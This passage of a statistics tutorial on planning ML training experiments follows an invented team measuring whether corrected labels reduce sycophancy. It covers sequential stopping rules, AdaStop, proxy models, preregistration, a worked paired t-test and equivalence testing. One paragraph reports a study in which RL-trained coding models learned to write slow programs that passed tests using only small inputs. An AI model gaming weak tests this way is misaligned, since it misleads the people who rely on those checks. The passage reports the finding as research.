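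With the Pocock threshold, an observed drop would typically need to be about 5.2 points to be significant after six pairs, and 3.1 points after 12. If the true effect is 4 points, the experiment would end at the first look 35% of the time. With a seed correlation of 0.5, this rises to 62%, and average compute use falls to about 166 GPU-hours.

The futility rule saves the most compute when the labels have no effect, because half of such experiments show no drop after six pairs. If the true effect is 4 points, the rule wrongly ends the experiment only 1% of the time.

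Larger experiments gain more from early looks. *Sequential Analysis* plans a study with 90% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, which takes 172 participants in a fixed design. If the effect is real, a two-look Pocock-type design averages 132 participants but can need up to 190, and an O'Brien-Fleming-type design averages 149 and can need up to 172.

### What small samples change

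Six pairs leave 5 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, so the difference must be very large for the t-test to stop the experiment at the first look. With a 4-point effect, the experiment stops there 35% of the time under Pocock and 7% of the time under O'Brien-Fleming. If the team knew the standard deviation exactly, those rates would be 55% and 26%.

The thresholds in the table come from looking up each p-value in the t distribution, a substitution that Bodden and colleagues warn can raise the false positive rate. Xu, Mütze and colleagues simulated designs with as few as five observations per condition at each stage in *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024). Uncorrected normal thresholds gave too many false positives. The t version was often too strict, though with skewed scores it could be too strict or too lenient. Their alternative is a permutation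 test that shuffles condition labels only within each stage and divides each difference by its standard error. It kept false positives close to the intended rate and had about the same power as the t version, but it could fail when the conditions differed in both noise and number of runs.

A permutation test can't reach significance at the team's first look, because the sign-flip test on six pairs can't give a p-value below .031 and the Pocock threshold is .0294.

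Before training, a team can test its stopping rule on scores from existing models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. Repeatedly drawing two random groups from this collection and applying the rule shows how often it falsely detects an effect. Adding a constant to one group's scores shows the rule's power to detect an effect of that size.

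### AdaStop

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a group-sequential test for comparing several training methods without assuming normal scores. The user chooses N, the number of new runs per method at each look, and K, the maximum number of looks. For two methods, AdaStop applies a permutation test to the difference between their total scores so far, shuffling the method labels only within each batch of runs. It sets the threshold at each look so that shuffled data would have at most a 0.05/K probability of first crossing a threshold at that look.

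With more than two methods, AdaStop compares the largest pairwise difference with the largest difference in each shuffle. If the pairwise difference is significant, AdaStop drops that comparison as settled, recalculates the threshold and tests the largest remaining difference. When that difference is not significant, all remaining comparisons stay open until the next batch of runs. A method with no open comparisons needs no more training. Mathieu and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the familywise error rate, across all comparisons and looks, at or below 5% when the hypothesis being tested is that two methods have identical score distributions.

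They tested AdaStop on Colas and colleagues' scores for two reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated running robot. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per algorithm on average. A fixed design needed 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power, but AdaStop could use up to 20. Two batches of six, the invented team's schedule, gave only 53% power and used 10.4 runs on average. Very small batches can make detection impossible. For example, one run per batch with three looks gives too few arrangements of the runs for any result to be significant.

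Mathieu and colleagues also compared four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, adding runs in batches of five up to a maximum of 30 per algorithm. On one task, five runs per algorithm were enough to settle every comparison involving the best algorithm. Comparisons that ended without a significant difference used all 30 runs. An optional shortcut ends such comparisons early, but its error rate has no theoretical guarantee yet.

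The main limitation is that the proof concerns whole distributions, while researchers usually want to compare averages. For averages, the guarantee holds only as the number of runs becomes large. In simulations with five batches of five runs, two methods had equal averages but differently shaped score distributions. The test gave false positives up to about 10% of the time when one method's scores had two equal peaks, and up to 20% of the time when one run in ten scored far from the rest, as a collapsed run might. Mathieu and colleagues therefore recommend setting the maximum number of runs per method to at least 30. They also note that the test formally shows only that two methods differ, not which is better, and that it handles one task at a time. AdaStop's shuffling also does not account for pairs, which is another drawback for the invented team.

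### Re-estimating the noise midway

The pilot's standard deviation of 3 points could be far from the true value. A team can update it partway through without looking at the difference between conditions. Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, analyse a way to do this with separate groups:

1. Put the scores from both conditions together, without labels, and calculate their standard deviation.
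2. Put this value into the sample-size formula, keeping the original smallest effect worth finding.
3. Train the additional runs the formula calls for.

In their example, researchers planned a trial of an anxiety treatment with 34 patients per group, assuming a standard deviation of 8. If the combined standard deviation were 6 after the first 15 patients per group, the trial would need just five more in each group.

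A real effect spreads the combined scores apart, which inflates the variance estimate. With n runs per condition and a true effect δ, the estimate is too high by δ²n/(4n − 2) on average. With six runs per condition and a 4-point effect, the invented team would get an average variance estimate of 13.4 instead of 9, and the formula would then give 13.1 runs per condition instead of 8.8. Posch and colleagues found that subtracting the expected excess made the final estimates more biased.

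This method is fairly safe because you can learn little from the spread of the scores about whether the difference is close to significance. In the simulations, false positives rose by at most half a percentage point when the first stage had fewer than ten observations per group. They rose because an experiment stops sooner when its noise happens to look low, which makes the final standard deviation slightly too small on average. The estimated effect also tends to be slightly too close to zero.

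Hiding which run in each pair had corrected labels works badly with paired seeds, because the effect inflates the variance estimate. With a 4-point effect, the average squared difference is 34, while the true variance is 18. A script with access to the run assignments can calculate the standard deviation of the differences and print only the number of further pairs needed. But an estimate from six pairs is as uncertain as the pilot's was, so the team would gain little.

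Updating the *effect* midway is riskier. If the team trains more runs because the observed drop is promising but not yet significant, this amounts to adding seeds after a near miss. *Adaptive trial designs*, a review of medical trials, reports that the FDA's draft guidance warned of more false positives and exaggerated effects. The review adds that someone who knows the rule for choosing the new sample size could use that size to work out the interim effect. A *combination test* avoids the extra false positives by analysing each stage separately and combining the results with weights fixed in advance. But separate t-tests on small stages lose degrees of freedom, and therefore power.

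### Estimates after an early stop

An experiment is most likely to stop early when chance has made the effect look large. If the true effect is 4 points and the team uses the Pocock design, the average measured drop will be about 5.4 points in experiments that end after six pairs, about 3.6 in those that continue, and 4.2 overall. In Neumann and colleagues' simulations of a true effect of one standard deviation, the median estimate among significant results was 1.16 with three looks and 1.09 with a fixed design.

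Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals also don't account for the earlier looks. In an example in *Sequential Analysis*, an ordinary p-value of .048 at the second look becomes .067 after adjustment. The chapter recommends reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, because later reviews that combine studies need the unadjusted ones.

### Keeping the number of runs fixed

The team keeps its fixed design of 12 pairs. O'Brien-Fleming would save only 8 GPU-hours on average if the effect were 4 points, and Pocock would save 41 but lower the power from 84% to 79%. Stopping for futility would save more but leave the team with an inconclusive result. The 95% interval extends about 4.5 points each way after six pairs, compared with 2.7 after 12, so even an observed drop of zero at six pairs would not rule out a 4-point effect.

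A team with enough GPUs can also train all the runs in a fixed design at once, whereas in a staged design it has to score each batch before starting the next. Stages are more useful when each condition can have several dozen runs, or when the team can use the saved compute for another experiment.

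## Choosing between more seeds and larger models

The team's 12 pairs all use the model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the team deploys that model, larger runs would add nothing. But if it wants to know how corrected labels would affect the model with 7 billion parameters, the small one is a *proxy model*, a stand-in that takes less compute to train, and the labels may affect the two sizes differently. The same 240 GPU-hours would be enough for two large runs per condition, which would measure the effect on the larger model directly but with a lot of noise.

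### Error from noise and error from size

Let d be the effect at the small size minus the effect at the target size. An experiment on small models misses the target effect by d plus a random error. The random error averages zero, so when we square the total and average it over many repetitions, the cross term disappears:

expected squared error = d² + 2σ²/n.

The first term is the squared *bias*, which stays the same no matter how many small runs the team trains. It is zero for an experiment at the target size.

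Let d be the difference in the effect between the two model sizes. With separate seeds and a standard deviation of 3 points, 12 small runs per condition give an expected squared error of d² + 18/12, or d² + 1.5, and two large runs per condition give 18/2, or 9. The small design is therefore more accurate unless d is more than about 2.7 points, where d² reaches 7.5. For example, if the effect is a 4-point drop at the small size, the small runs give the better estimate when the drop at the large size is 2 points, but not when it is 1 point.

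For a budget B, and costs c_S and c_L for a small and a large run, the break-even difference is

d = 2σ√[(c_L − c_S)/B].

Quadrupling the team's budget would halve it to 1.4 points. Pairing seeds with a correlation of 0.5 at both sizes would lower it to 1.9. More compute and less noise both strengthen the case for larger models, because they reduce the error from noise but not the bias.

With two large runs per condition, the minimum detectable effect is 17 points, so the large design would almost never reach significance, even where its estimate is more accurate than the small design's. The small design can give a significant result that does not hold for the large model. If corrected labels cut sycophancy by 4 points at the small size and did nothing at the large one, the 12 pairs would still give a significant result about 84% of the time, and readers could not tell from the p-value that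 the effect was absent at the large size.

### A ranking that reversed

Li's comparison of fine-tuning methods contains a shift much larger than 2.7 points. The table gives percent accuracy on school math problems. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it follows the requested format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, flexible scoring |
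|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO was 15.7 points behind SFT at 1.5 billion parameters but 9.4 points ahead at 7 billion. It came last at all three smaller sizes, so testing several small models would have made a team more confident in the wrong conclusion about the 7-billion-parameter model.

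Each score at 7 billion parameters comes from one effective run, because Li repeated only the smaller models after fixing the seeds. If large runs vary as much as those at 1.5 billion parameters, which had a pooled standard deviation of 1.46 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. SimPO leads SFT by much more than that, but it leads DPO by only 2 points. For chance to explain the whole 25-point shift, the standard deviation at 7 billion parameters would have to be about 9 points. So SimPO probably overtook SFT on this score, but the data do not show that it became the best method.

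Answer format explains about a third of the reversal. In Li's original runs, which have both kinds of score at both sizes, SimPO gained 20.6 points on SFT from the smaller model to the larger under strict scoring and 13.2 under flexible scoring. With flexible scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, less than a point ahead of SFT. The ranking still changes with model size under flexible scoring, as SFT falls from first to last and DPO rises from fourth to first.

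At 3 billion parameters, format matters even more. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring. SFT raised the strict score to 18% but lowered the flexible score to 44%, so whether it helped depends on the scoring method. The invented team faces a similar risk if its sycophancy grader treats a small model's short answers differently from a large model's longer ones. The team could have people check a sample of grades at each model size.

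Adapters are the other complication, because Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA and the smaller ones with full training. The two methods gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, but most of those figures come from single runs with very low strict scores. Li also used one learning rate throughout, although adapters usually need a higher rate than full training. SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters, and an undertrained adapter could be one reason. Another is that the larger model already scored 75.8% and had less to learn from example answers.

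An effect can depend on model size. *ADPO* (2025) compares its new method with DPO on preference data with many wrong labels, using ten seeds and networks with a hidden width of at most 256. The new method's advantage was 0.10 in the smallest network (0.516 against 0.420) and 0.30 in the largest (0.718 against 0.416). The paper attributes the growing gap to larger networks memorising wrong labels under DPO, but DPO's score hardly changed with size, so almost all of the growth came from improvement in the new method. The networks are tiny, but the result matters to a team correcting labels because the harm from bad labels may also change with size.

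The other study, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. When the tests used only small inputs, the models learned to write programs that were too slow for large inputs. Stricter tests reduced this failure, but the models then wrote more incorrect programs. The smaller model already showed this trade-off on problems of medium difficulty, while the larger one showed it only on hard problems. Testing both models only on medium problems would have suggested that the effect disappears with size. The invented team could make the same mistake when it measures how often a model abandons correct answers, because a larger model may keep its correct answers on easy questions. The team's test should therefore include questions that are hard for the larger model.

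### Evidence that small models can guide

Studies of pretraining data are more encouraging. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text datasets. They ranked the datasets by benchmark accuracy at a small model size and checked each pair against the average of three runs at the largest. Ranking at 150 million parameters, which takes roughly 2% of the compute, identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and the 80% includes easy pairs, where the two datasets were far apart in accuracy. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

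These predictions depended strongly on the choice of score. On two programming benchmarks, small models almost never solved a problem, so their accuracy was no use for prediction. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, about 80% of decisions were correct. *Signal and Noise* used the same models and found that predictions were better on benchmarks where the differences between texts were large relative to the noise (a correlation of 0.79). Neither the differences nor the noise alone predicted this. A small model's wrong prediction can therefore come from noise, which more seeds would fix, rather than from a difference between model sizes.

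In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their prediction loss, rather than benchmark accuracy, on six tests. The datasets generally ranked much the same whether the models had 57 million parameters or 760 million, though the larger models took 175 times as much compute to train. This held even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. But the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and took 1/370 of the large models' compute, predicted the large models' results poorly on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

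The largest of these studies suggests that some failures come from the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) completed over 20,000 training runs with 23 datasets and target models of up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the large models separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three small models they tried.

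Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_v the gradient on the test data, and H the curvature of the test loss. The change in test loss is approximately

−η(g_v · g) + (η²/2)gᵀHg.

The first term measures how well the training data move the model towards lower test loss. The second depends on the curvature and shrinks faster as η falls, so only the first matters at a very low learning rate. The ranking of datasets by the first term tends to stay the same across model sizes. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can reverse that ranking. In one example, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which of two versions of the same dataset looked better.

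The size gap between the small and large models also matters. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses smaller models to predict how many times a larger one should repeat its training data. The predictions matched the best measured choice in all four tests at 80 million parameters. At 520 million parameters they were less reliable, and the predicted choice for a set of medical texts raised the loss substantially.

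### What a high correlation leaves open

All of these studies test whether the same option is better at different model sizes, but the team's formula depends on how much the effect differs between sizes. If every label correction reduced sycophancy by twice as much in the small model as in the large one, the correlation between sizes would be perfect. But an 8-point effect in the small model would then be 4 points in the large one, and that 4-point difference is well above the break-even of 2.7.

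Even for choosing the best option, a correlation guarantees less than it seems to. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest possible loss from choosing with a proxy evaluator whose scores have a given correlation r with the real outcomes. When someone picks the best of K options separately for each task, the correlation can't rule out even the worst possible choice unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. With five options, guaranteeing a loss of at most five points on a 100-point scale requires a correlation of about 0.9995.

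Viola's figures describe worst cases without showing how likely they are, but they are easy to reproduce with Wang and colleagues' 23 datasets. If small models put the 13th-best dataset first and ranked the others in exactly the right order, the rank correlation would still be 0.92. Wang and colleagues did not run into this problem, because they also measured how much performance the small models' top choices lost at the large size, and low learning rates consistently reduced that loss. A team that checks only the correlation can't rule the problem out.

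These findings also may not carry over to behaviour after preference training. The studies trained models from scratch on ordinary text and measured prediction loss or multiple-choice accuracy. The invented team changes a reward model, trains a chat model against it, and counts a behaviour in sampled answers. A small change in the reward model could have little effect on loss but a large effect on flattery. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help here either, because a fine-tuned model might then hardly change, and the team wants to measure the effect under the recipe it actually uses.

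König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue that small models alone can never show whether an effect holds at larger sizes, because an effect belongs to a particular training recipe and model size is part of the recipe. Retraining small models can show that a change causes an effect at that size, and more seeds make the estimate more precise, but checking whether the effect is the same at a larger size requires larger runs. In the extreme case, a behaviour that appears only above some size can't be studied below it.

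The check need not be repeated for every experiment. If it were, proxy models would be pointless, since anyone able to run the large experiment would simply run it. König and colleagues accept that theory, or a record of successful predictions for similar questions, can also support the assumption. Such a record exists for pretraining loss, and they cite a model of 67 billion parameters whose performance its developers predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The team has no comparable record for the effect of corrected labels on sycophancy, so it should treat the assumption as untested.

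### Three ways to spend 240 GPU-hours

The team could also split the same 240 GPU-hours between six small runs per condition and one large pair. The effect estimate from the small runs has a variance of 18/6, or 3, and the estimate from the large pair has a variance of 18. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives the small runs six-sevenths of the weight and the large pair one-seventh.

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in estimating the effect at the large size, assuming separate seeds and equal noise at both sizes.

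| Difference in effect between sizes (points) | 12 small runs per condition | 2 large runs per condition | 6 small runs per condition and one large pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The mixed plan is the most accurate only when the difference is between about 2 and 3 points, and even then only by a small margin. It also weakens the small experiment. With six pairs and a seed correlation of zero, that experiment's power to detect a 4-point effect falls from 84% to about 46%.

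The large pair can't make up for this by showing whether the effect is the same at both sizes. The difference between its estimate and the small runs' estimate has a standard error of √(3 + 18), or 4.6 points, so the effect would have to differ by about 13 points between sizes for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The direction of the large pair's result is weak evidence too. If corrected labels reduced sycophancy by 4 points at the large size, one pair would show a drop 83% of the time, but it would show a drop 50% of the time even if the corrected labels had no effect.

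A single pair is more useful for finding large problems. It shows whether the recipe trains properly at the larger size, whether the grader works on the answers, and roughly how sycophantic the large model is. If only 5% of the large model's answers were sycophantic with the original labels, a 4-point drop would remove most of the sycophancy, whereas the same drop from the small model's 40% would remove a tenth of it. One run is enough to detect the gap between 5% and 40%. If the team has already trained a large model on the original labels, it can measure that model's sycophancy without training anything new.

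Checking properly would take far more compute. To detect a 4-point difference in effect between sizes with 80% power, the team would need about 34 large pairs, or 4,080 GPU-hours, in addition to its 12 small pairs. Measuring a 4-point effect directly at the large size takes 11 pairs, or 1,320 GPU-hours. Repeating the experiment at the target size therefore takes less compute than proving that the small experiment was a good substitute.

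With 240 GPU-hours, the team keeps its 12 small pairs and limits its claim to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The large design would suit a team better if it cared only about the best estimate at the large size and had good reason to expect a difference of more than 2.7 points. That team would have to accept that its result is very unlikely to be significant.

### Noise at another size

The calculations above assume that the large model has the same standard deviation as the small one, 3 points. If the large model's standard deviation were 1.5 points, the break-even difference would fall from 2.7 points to 0.9. If it were 4.5, the break-even difference would rise to 4.3. Two large runs per condition are too few to estimate the standard deviation accurately enough to correct a wrong assumption.

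Published results do not show a consistent trend in run-to-run noise with model size. Li reports that DPO became less stable between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with the standard deviation rising from 0.61 to 2.01 points. Li divides by n in both calculations; dividing by n − 1 gives 0.75 and 2.84 points. The larger model had only two runs, at 16.45% and 12.43%, so the 95% interval for its standard deviation is 1.3 to 91 points. If the two sizes were equally noisy, the larger model would still look at least this much noisier about 6% of the time. The two runs may also have differed mainly in answer format, which dominated the scores at that size.

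Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy varied less between seeds in the larger model. With three seeds per condition, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. But other measures from the same large models were noisier. The share of wrong programs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points after training with the loose tests and 3.3 after training with all the tests. Three seeds are too few to establish that the two conditions differ in noise, but an experiment planned around accuracy's standard deviation of 0.5 points would have had far too few runs to study this kind of failure.

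When noise is low, a smaller difference is enough to justify using a larger model. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs took about 11,300 GPU-hours, as much compute as 18 runs of the smaller model. Even so, their accuracy figures imply a break-even difference of at most about 0.7 points.

### Cheaper training as a substitute

A team can also fit more runs into its compute budget by using less compute for each one. This adds the same kind of bias as using a smaller model, because the reduced recipe may have a different effect from the full one.

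*Shorter training* is the simplest way to save compute. Halving the training would cut each of the team's small runs from 10 GPU-hours to 6. The team could then do 20 runs per condition instead of 12, which would lower the variance of the estimated effect from 1.5 to 0.9. Stopping early is worthwhile only if it changes the effect by less than the square root of that reduction, √0.6 or about 0.8 points. If sycophancy builds up gradually during reinforcement learning, the effect could easily change by more.

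Early results can also reverse. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They describe the gain in a model's score after compute C as

gain = G / [1 + (C_m/C)^b],

where G is the most that the recipe can ever gain, C_m is the compute at which it has gained half of that, and b sets how steeply it improves. Suppose one recipe has G = 20 points and C_m = 10 GPU-hours, another has G = 30 and C_m = 40, and b is 1 for both. After 10 GPU-hours the first has gained 10 points and the second 6. They are level at 50, and from then on the second is ahead. Khatri and colleagues found real recipes that behave in this way.

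They also found that stable recipes follow the curve closely enough to predict later results. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, leaving out the earliest stretch, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. This worked for the share of problems solved on data like the training data, and each fit needs many measurements during the run. The invented team can take a simpler approach and score a checkpoint from halfway through each planned run. This will show whether the effect of the labels is visible by then, which would help the team design its next experiment. However, a halfway checkpoint has not been through the final fall in the learning rate, so it differs from a run planned to be that short.

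Adapters and low-precision weights mainly save memory, so a larger model may fit on the available hardware. In Li's study, training the 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 13 minutes with or without LoRA. The team's recipe already uses adapters, so using them doesn't make its experiment less valid. A developer that trains its deployed model in full would have to assume that results from adapters also hold for full training. The noise may also change, as it seemed to in Verma's comparison of 4-bit and uncompressed weights.

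*Sharing an early stage* between runs is safe when that stage comes before the change being tested. Zheng and colleagues spent about 9,700 GPU-hours training their 32-billion-parameter model to use programming tools, then started all six runs of a reward comparison from the resulting checkpoint. Repeating that stage for each run would have taken twice as many GPU-hours as the six runs did. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only to models that start from that checkpoint.

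Sharing a stage that the change affects is much worse. Suppose the team trains one reward model on each set of labels and uses it for all 12 reinforcement learning runs in that condition, and that half of the run-to-run variance, 4.5 of the 9, comes from training the reward model. The variance of the estimated effect would then be 2 × 4.5 + 2 × 4.5/12, or 9.75, and the standard error would be 3.1 points instead of 1.2. As with a single set of corrected labels, more reinforcement learning runs would not reduce the shared part, and the team could not detect it from the spread among the scores.

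The team could save even more compute by training the finished chat model, which is already sycophantic, a little further on corrected labels. König and colleagues warn that this kind of shortcut can change the question an experiment answers. Their example is privacy research that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on private text, to avoid the compute of including the text once in pretraining. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these experiments overstate how much private text would leak. For the team, further training would show whether corrected labels can remove existing sycophancy. That may be more useful to know if the team only wants to repair its current model, but it would not show that the original labels caused the problem.

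## Writing the plan and reading the result

The team writes down its whole plan before it scores any model trained on corrected labels, because after seeing the scores it could settle any open choice in favour of the result it hopes for, even without meaning to. Recording a dated plan before the results exist is called *preregistration*.

### The plan

| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training on the corrected labels lower sycophancy under the current recipe? | The team must decide whether to pay for more rechecking |
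| Arms | Original labels and corrected labels | A third arm would leave only eight runs per condition |
| Pilot | Six original-label runs | They measure the noise and later form half of six pairs |
| Pairing | 12 seeds, each used in both arms with the same data order | Subtraction removes any shift that a seed causes in both arms |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of sycophantic answers among 2,000 from the final model | It covers both behaviours that the labelling errors should affect |
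| Test | Two-sided paired t-test at .05, with a sign-flip test as a check | The decision depends on the average effect |
| Target effect | A drop of 4 points | A smaller drop would not justify the raters' time |
| Failed runs | Keep collapsed runs, and repeat crashed ones with the same seed | The recipe causes collapses, but not crashes |
| Stages | No comparison until all the runs are finished | Stopping early would save little and leave a wide interval |
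| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | Two large runs per condition could detect only a 17-point effect |

The plan records the design's power to detect a 4-point drop, assuming a seed correlation of zero. This power is 84% if the standard deviation is 3 points and 53% if it is 4.4 points.

The team also states in the plan how it will use the result. Like Reveron-Fonseca, the team requires an effect to be both significant and large enough to matter. It will do more rechecking if the 95% interval for the drop lies above zero and the estimate is at least 4 points. If the true drop is exactly 4 points, the estimate will be below 4 about half the time. The team can accept that because a 4-point drop is only just large enough to justify more rechecking.

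| Work | Runs | Training (GPU-hours) | Scoring (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: original labels, seeds 1 to 6 | 6 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Corrected labels, seeds 1 to 6 | 6 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Both arms, seeds 7 to 12 | 12 | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Whole experiment | 24 | 192 | 48 | 240 |

The ledger leaves out the seed checks, which take minutes, and has no reserve for crashes. The team therefore trains the pair for seed 12 last and drops it if reruns have used up its compute. Eleven pairs still give 80% power at a seed correlation of zero, and dropping the pair can't bias the result because the decision doesn't depend on the scores.

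Krishnamachari also recommends shuffling the order of the runs, so that changes in hardware or software over time don't coincide with one condition. The pilot doesn't follow this advice because its six original-label runs all come first. The team therefore fixes its software and grader versions. If its arithmetic is deterministic, it also reruns the first few hundred steps of one pilot run before training the six partners, to check that the losses are still the same. For seeds 7 to 12, it picks at random which arm to train first.

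A plan helps only if nobody can quietly change it. Reveron-Fonseca's software stored a hash of the plan and stopped an experiment if its plan had changed. It also kept 64 test maps sealed until the analysis was settled. A plan can also specify how to treat an earlier estimate. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits the effect of test questions leaked into training data, registered a plan to repeat an earlier estimate with three new seeds for each of four models. The paper would print the old estimate beside the new one if they differed by at least five points, but they differed by one.

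### From run scores to an interval

Suppose the experiment runs as planned and gives these invented scores. The first six original-label scores are the pilot's.

| Seed | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 33 | 8 |
| 2 | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| 3 | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| 5 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| 6 | 42 | 39 | 3 |
| 7 | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| 8 | 43 | 32 | 11 |
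| 9 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| 11 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| 12 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Average | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The squared distances of the 12 drops from their average of 5 add up to 128. Dividing by 11 gives a variance of 11.6, so the standard deviation of the drops is 3.41 points. The standard error of the average is 3.41/√12, or 0.98. With 11 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors each way:

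5 ± 2.20 × 0.98 = 2.8 to 7.2 points.

The t statistic is 5/0.98, or 5.1, which gives p = .0004. The sign-flip test uses 4,096 combinations of signs. No drop is negative, so only the observed signs and their complete reversal give an average this far from zero. Each counts twice because seed 9's drop is zero, so flipping its sign changes nothing. The p-value is therefore 4/4,096, or .001, which supports the same conclusion as the t-test.

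Krishnamachari advises reporting the absolute effect first, then the relative effect, the interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the test. The team could write: "Correcting the labels lowered sycophancy by 5 points, from 40% to 35% of answers, a relative reduction of one eighth (95% interval 2.8 to 7.2 points). This result is for our 1.5-billion-parameter model and current recipe, with 12 paired seeds (paired t-test, p = .0004)."

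### Three possible results

The invented result is a clear effect and meets both parts of the team's rule, so the team pays for more rechecking. The experiment shows that the corrections reduced sycophancy, but the reduction may not be worth its cost, because the interval still includes drops of less than 4 points.

Suppose the interval had instead run from −1 to +5 points, where a negative drop means more sycophancy. The estimate would be 2 points, with a standard error of 1.36 and a p-value of about .17. It would be wrong to report that correcting the labels made no difference, because the data would be compatible with a slight increase in sycophancy, no change, or a drop larger than the one the team set out to find. The team would call the result inconclusive and would not pay for rechecking yet. Nugent and Deng's first experiment, with five seeds, was similarly inconclusive.

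In the third case, the interval runs from −1.2 to +1.4 points. An interval this narrow would require a seed correlation of about 0.77 if each condition had a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimate is again close to zero, but the interval excludes every effect the team would act on, so the team could conclude that these corrections have little effect on sycophancy under its recipe. It couldn't conclude that rater errors are harmless, because the second raters may have missed the errors that matter most, and errors could affect behaviours the team didn't measure.

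### Equivalence testing

An ordinary test assumes there is no effect, so it can fail to reject that assumption but can't support it. An *equivalence test* assumes instead that the effect is at least as large as some *margin*, which the researchers choose in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. If they can reject that assumption, they have evidence that the effect is smaller than the margin.

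The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, tests each direction separately. For the team, one test checks whether the data rule out a drop of 4 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an increase of 4 points or more. Both must be significant at .05. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −4 and +4. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. Krishnamachari uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

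| Result | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Shows an effect? | Shows an effect smaller than 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 2.8 to 7.2 | 3.2 to 6.8 | Yes | No |
| Inconclusive | −1.0 to 5.0 | −0.4 to 4.4 | No | No |
| Close to zero | −1.2 to 1.4 | −1.0 to 1.2 | No | Yes |

An interval can also pass both tests. For example, an interval of 1 to 3 points would indicate a real drop, but one too small to matter to the team.

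Knopov and Shvai apply this method to training runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. If two methods are truly identical, the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

n = 2 × [(1.645 + 1.28) × σ/δ]²,

where δ is now the margin. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because an unlucky estimate can now fail on either side. For the team, the formula gives 9.6 runs per condition before the small-sample correction.

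With 12 pairs and a seed correlation of zero, the team has about an 83% chance of showing equivalence if the corrected labels have no effect. The chance falls to about 71% if the true drop is 1 point and 43% if it is 2. A 4-point margin suits the team's decision, but anyone claiming that rater errors are harmless would need a smaller one. A 2-point margin requires about 40 pairs, or 800 GPU-hours.

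Knopov and Shvai developed the method after Knopov ran into this problem in an earlier study. Knopov had trained two versions of an image model twice each and compared how well they recognised unfamiliar images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages differed by less than 0.006, but the test did not show equivalence within 0.01 (p = .33). Later calculations found that, with two runs per version, the test had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. For an 80% chance, the study needed 12 runs per version, even if the versions were identical. That figure is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% range of 4 to 3,542, because the noise estimate came from only four runs.

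### Why low power exaggerates effects

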